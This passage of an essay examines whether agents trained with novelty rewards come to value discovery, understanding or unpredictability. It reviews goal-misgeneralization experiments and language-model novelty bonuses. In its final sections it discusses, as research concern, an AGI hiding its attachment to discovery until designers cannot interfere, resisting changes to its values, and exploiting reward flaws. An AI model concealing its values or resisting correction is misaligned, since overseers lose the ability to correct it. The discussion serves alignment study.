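| Discovery | ignores it | doesn't pay | works on it | works it out again |
| Unpredictability | keeps watching | doesn't pay | tries it until it stops being surprising | tries it until it stops being surprising |

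The unsolved puzzle mainly tests whether the agent can do this sort of work. The textbook and the forgotten puzzle better distinguish valuing understanding from valuing discovery. An agent that values discovery has nothing left to find in the textbook, and might even welcome the erasure because it could then discover the contents again.

The forgotten puzzle is a less conclusive test, because an agent that values any jump in knowledge might take the saved copy and move on. Viteri and colleagues compare reward formulas using an example in which an agent can have complete information at once or less information in stages. Offering this choice could help, because an agent that values understanding should take the complete information, while one that counts its discoveries might prefer the stages.

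How much the agent will give up for each option also matters. An agent that gave equal weight to new sights, understanding and unpredicted events would prefer static to a proof, because static is both new and unpredictable while the proof offers only understanding. That single choice would make it look as if the agent cared only about randomness. If every option used up battery power, the experimenters could see that the agent would give up some power for the proof too.

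The agent should sample each option beforehand, or it might open a door just to see what is there. The experimenters should also train a second agent in the same building without the novelty reward, to see which preferences the reward causes. They should train several agents of each kind, because an agent's values may depend on which concept it learned first.

A clear result from the four choices could rule out many things the agent might value, but not those that would lead it to make the same choices. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a similar example of an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. If every label in its training is right, the agent could learn to give either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. The two differ only on code that fools the engineer.

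### Coins, keys and coloured shapes

Nobody appears to have run this test on an agent trained with a novelty reward. The closest experiments use ordinary task rewards and simpler goals.

The experiment with the coin that was always in the same place comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and the coin is at the far right.

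When the coin moved, the agent might have kept running to the end because it wanted to move right or to reach the wall there. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there. But its value function gave the highest value to standing next to the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no detectable difference. The part of the agent that chose actions had therefore learned a different goal from the part that estimated value. Experimenters who want to know what an agent values should look at both parts, at least in agents that don't use the value function to choose between plans.

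In another test, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had mostly learned the colour.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, came closest to running the test on a large scale. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze, and then trained most of them again with a different object. Afterwards, they tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, using 100 mazes for each pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

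The agents chose consistently, although nothing in training required this. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent. In about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem. What stands out to an agent therefore seems to depend on the details of the set-up, and it would be risky to guess in advance whether newness or understanding will stand out more.

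Values from the first round also survived the second, and made it harder for new ones to form. Brown and Young explain this with a model inspired by research on animal learning. In a simplified version, training raises the values of an object's colour and shape equally until they add up to 1. An agent trained on a red cross ends up with 0.5 for "red" and 0.5 for "cross". If it then trains on a red ring, "red" is already at 0.5, so training adds only 0.25 each to "red" and "ring", bringing them to 0.75 and 0.25. "Cross" stays at 0.5. The agent therefore prefers a black cross to a black ring, even though it trained on a ring more recently.

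This supports the idea that a concept learned early can keep its value, but a version of the model that ignored training order predicted the choices almost as well. Brown and Young also used only one kind of network, trained each agent once, and rewarded visible objects rather than anything as abstract as understanding.

### More varied training

Varied training can correct a learned goal. Langosco and colleagues found that agents became much better at pursuing the coin when it was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find coins anywhere.

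*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a training method that can help when such levels are very rare. Suppose the coin is in an unusual place in one level out of a thousand. An agent that always runs to the end loses only about a thousandth of its average reward, so training puts little pressure on it to change. The method instead tries to reduce the agent's largest regret, which is the gap between the best possible score in a level and the score the agent gets, so a single bad level counts in full even if it is rare. Agents trained this way were less likely to learn the wrong goal, though some still did.

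With a novelty reward, varied training could teach the agent to value the wrong thing. In CoinRun the reward formula was right, so extra variety taught the agent what the designer wanted. But if the designer rewards prediction error and adds a screen of static to the training building, the agent earns points for watching the static. The extra variety would then teach it to value unpredictability instead of understanding.

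### Language models trained with novelty bonuses

Several research groups now give language models a bonus for unusual answers, usually while training them on maths problems that a program can check. They test whether the models get better at maths, but not whether the models come to value novelty.

The novelty bonus usually depends on the answer being correct. *ExTra* (2026) rewards an answer for differing from earlier answers to the same question only if it is correct. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) rewards correct answers whose reasoning a frozen earlier version of the model would have been unlikely to produce. Curiosity-Driven Exploration (*CDE*, 2025) instead caps the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward to discourage the model from producing odd but worse answers.

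Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, found that applying a novelty bonus to all answers made training unstable, because the model could get more reward by writing "novel garbage". Even when only correct answers could earn the bonus, adding it directly to the model's reward made answers more varied but slightly less accurate than ordinary training did. The model also did worse than before training on tests of other abilities, such as general knowledge.

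One solution uses two models, an explorer and a student. The explorer gets the bonus, a filter removes its wrong or repetitive answers, and the student learns from the rest. The student then trains on a reward for correctness alone. On five sets of maths problems, the smallest model averaged 45.6 per cent with ordinary training, 45.1 with the bonus added directly, and 51.8 when it learned from explorers over several rounds.

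Punjwani and Goldblum didn't set out to study this, but their student never receives a novelty reward, so training can't credit any of its concepts for earning one. The student might still pick up an interest in novelty by imitating the explorer's answers, but it seems less likely to develop that interest than a model that had earned the bonus itself.

We can't tell from any of these bonuses alone what a model has learned to value. If only correct answers can earn the bonus, the model might value being right in an unusual way, or particular turns of phrase, or nothing beyond passing the check. To find out, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with the bonus and one without, and then offer both the four choices with no bonus. They need the copy trained without the bonus for comparison, since a language model might choose the puzzle just because people in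 its training text like puzzles.

### Seeking information only as a means

An agent may also work on the puzzle because information has been useful to it before. Rentschler and Roberts (2025) showed in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* that agents can learn to seek useful information without any novelty reward. They trained a small language model to choose between three levers that paid out with different, unknown probabilities. The only reward was the payout. The probabilities stayed the same for an average of 30 rounds, so finding the best lever early could increase later payouts.

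The agent scored 0.70 on a scale where choosing at random scores 0 and knowing the best lever from the start scores 1. A standard method for balancing exploration with collecting rewards scored 0.61. The agent's score fell to 0.04 when the probabilities lasted only one round on average, and to about zero when the agent had very little memory.

The agent also explored about as well when its training didn't count payouts from later rounds, so it can't have learned to explore for the sake of those payouts. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that its choices were close to random while it had little evidence and became steadier as evidence built up. An agent can therefore appear to seek information without valuing it, either for its own sake or as a means to reward.

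Experimenters could deal with part of this problem by making the information useless and making sure the agent knew. For example, they could offer to sell the agent information about which lever is best just before replacing all three. An agent that wants information only to get higher payouts should refuse to pay.

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) describes a similar pattern in a reward function that a program learned rather than one a person wrote. An agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in one place for 200 attempts. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to go straight there. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) even uses "curious" to describe a language model that gathers only the information it needs for its task.

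But an agent can keep pursuing a means after the means has stopped being useful. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the icons showing how many keys it was carrying.

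An agent might come to treat information in the same way. If it gave up reward to learn about levers it would never use again, it would seem to value information for its own sake, even if the habit came from an ordinary task. Comparing it with an agent trained without a novelty reward would at least show whether that reward caused the habit.

### Does a capable agent need to value curiosity?

Nate Soares argues in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that people confuse three things: curiosity as something we enjoy for its own sake, the drive evolution gave us, and the behaviour that helps us learn about the world. A capable AI will need the behaviour but won't necessarily enjoy it. Soares makes the same point about survival. A robot can't fetch coffee if a truck hits it, so it has a reason to stay out of the road whether or not it fears death.

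*Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains how an AI could do without curiosity. It could estimate what a piece of information is worth and compare that with the effort of getting it. Someone who sees an odd patch of ground may dig out of curiosity and find treasure. An AI could notice from past cases that odd patches sometimes hide something valuable. If one patch in 500 hides something worth 1,000 and digging takes effort worth 1, digging gains 1 on average. If only one in 5,000 does, digging loses 0.8 on average, and the AI leaves the patch alone.

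On this view, an AI that already makes such estimates has no reason to give itself a love of discovery. Similarly, few people would want a pill that made them love opening car doors, because they might then keep opening doors instead of driving to the shops.

One reader of Soares's essay objects that his argument explains what a superintelligence could do but not how an agent would become one. Byrnes gives a similar reason for wanting a curiosity drive early in training.

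Another reader replies that agents will learn to explore if exploring increases their reward, and that artificial agents may need less curiosity than animals. A kitten must learn to hunt from scratch, but an engineer can copy a trained network into any number of robots. The robots can share what they learn and also learn from recordings of people. Each robot could even act with complete confidence on a different theory, so the group would explore even if no robot in it was curious.

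The experiment with levers gives this reply some support, but Rentschler and Roberts's agent learned when to explore from records of randomly chosen actions. Random choices can produce useful training data when there are only three levers, but they would rarely do so in a maze where they reach the exit once in a million attempts. So a novelty reward may still be needed somewhere in training, even if the finished agent doesn't need to value novelty.

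Soares's argument also doesn't tell us what an agent will value if its designers reward it for exploring. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* says in a footnote that such an AI might develop its own instincts and desires about information, though probably not human ones. It also suggests that an AI with a curiosity drive might replace it with something more efficient. That seems plausible if the AI cares more about other things and the drive interferes with them. But an AI that valued discovery above all else would have the same reason to keep that value as anyone has to refuse the car-door pill.

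If a capable agent works hard to find things out, that is little evidence that it values understanding or discovery, because an agent with almost any other goal might do the same.

### Switching the novelty reward off

A designer who doesn't want the finished agent to value novelty could stop giving it the bonus. Designers commonly reduce the bonus gradually. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a bonus that never fades can keep an agent exploring things it already understands and draw it away from the best way to do its task.

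What happens to the agent's values then depends on whether the value function is still learning. Suppose "discovery" has a weight of 1 and is the only concept active when the agent discovers something. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of 0, each discovery changes the weight as follows:

w ← w + 0.1(0 − w) = 0.9w

After 20 unrewarded discoveries, the weight is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. After 44, it is below 0.01.

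The weight falls only when the agent discovers something. If the designer switches off the bonus and then has the agent sort parcels for a year, with nothing new to learn, the weight stays at 1. The agent would be as keen on discovery as ever if the designer then sent it to a library. Brown and Young found something similar in their basic experiments, where an agent that was trained on a second object and no longer saw the first continued to value features that only the first object had.

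The designer can therefore determine which values survive by choosing the agent's surroundings. One example is the agent that gives a weight of 1/3 each to new sights, understanding and unpredicted events. If it sees only unrewarded static after the bonus ends, its weights for new sights and unpredicted events fall towards zero, while its weight for understanding stays at 1/3. This might suit a designer who wanted the agent to value understanding.

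The agent might also learn that discoveries are no longer rewarded where it is now, but keep some of its interest in them. Suppose the designer moves it to a new building when the bonus ends. "Discovery" starts at 1 and "new building" at 0, and both are active whenever the agent makes an unrewarded discovery. The update rule lowers them equally until they cancel out, at 0.5 and −0.5. The agent then expects no reward from a discovery in the new building. In a third building, where "new building" is inactive, it still values discovery at 0.5.

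If discoveries help with the agent's task, the value it gives them should fall only to the level of their usefulness. A discovery that leads to an average task reward of 0.3 would end up with a value of about 0.3. This is roughly what the designer would want, except that the agent might also give a value of 0.3 to discoveries that don't help with anything, much like the agent that collected useless keys.

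If the designer instead freezes the value function when the bonus ends, the weight stays at 1, and the agent keeps seeking discoveries that no longer bring it any reward.

### When to switch it off

In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes suggests turning off an AGI's curiosity drive once the AGI is intelligent enough. He expects that this won't harm its abilities and will eventually improve them. He therefore considers curiosity less of a problem than some other parts of alignment, which nobody has a plan for.

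But nobody knows when that point comes. A designer who turns the drive off too early might end up with an AGI that never learns enough to see that exploring is useful. One who waits too long might have an AGI that is strongly attached to discovery and capable of acting on it. Byrnes worries that trial and error may be the only way to find the right time.

Trial and error works well for today's agents. Researchers train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they don't like the result, and try again with a different reward or different surroundings. *The technical alignment problem* argues that this will stop working once an AI can plan around it. An AGI that valued discovery might hide this until its designers could no longer interfere, if it foresaw that they would remove the value. It might also avoid unrewarded discoveries, expecting them to weaken its desire for more.

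Byrnes describes how the source of an AGI's safety has to change as it becomes more capable. At first, its values are more or less random, but it isn't capable enough to stop people from changing them. Later, it could stop them, so by then it must be willing to let them continue. A designer who wants an agent to value discovery less should therefore start early, while the agent can't yet resist and still encounters enough unrewarded discoveries for the updates to work.

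### Too much fitting or too little

The updates that make a value fade also fit the agent's values more closely to the rewards that remain. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* presents this as a dilemma. If the updates continue long enough, the agent may come to want whatever exploits the flaws in its reward function. If they stop earlier, its values depend on what it happened to learn first and on how it applies its concepts to new situations.

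Byrnes sees one advantage in a very close fit, because people can study the formula in advance and predict some of what the agent will do. An agent whose values stopped changing halfway is harder to predict.

One compromise is to stop the updates after a fixed time. Byrnes doubts that this would work for an agent's values, because the value the designer wants isn't necessarily the simplest or the first to form. With a novelty reward, understanding may well be the last of the three concepts to form, in which case stopping early would preserve a desire for new sights or surprises. Stopping early often works for ordinary prediction because a program that learns from noisy data may pick up the real pattern before it starts memorising the noise.

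Byrnes finds it more promising to stop some updates and allow others. His example is human compassion. He thinks people learn what compassion responds to only when other people are physically present. That would explain why most people don't gradually learn to harm absent friends whenever they can get away with it. A designer might similarly let the value of discovery change only while the agent works on problems that people have checked for flaws such as static or encrypted zeros.

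Such a designer would still face the problem that concepts change as an agent learns more, which Byrnes considers the larger danger of stopping updates. In familiar cases, understanding the lifts means being able to predict, explain and repair them. Suppose the agent later builds a vast model that predicts everything about a city but that neither the agent nor anyone else can explain. Its training doesn't determine whether the agent would count this as understanding.

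A person in that position could notice whether the model still felt interesting or satisfying, but an agent with its novelty reward switched off has no such signal. Byrnes suggests that an agent facing such a case might form a preference almost at random, dislike every option, or replace its old concept with new ones that it doesn't care about.

Researchers disagree about how badly this would turn out. Some expect an AI in this position to go wrong gradually or make philosophical mistakes, while others expect it to wipe out humanity. Byrnes leans towards the more obvious kinds of disaster but admits he has no crisp argument. One reader of *Perils* replies that language models can already reason sensibly about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions they learned from people. Byrnes answers a similar objection by noting that human writing is full of science fiction, so cases that seem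 strange to us may be familiar to a language model.
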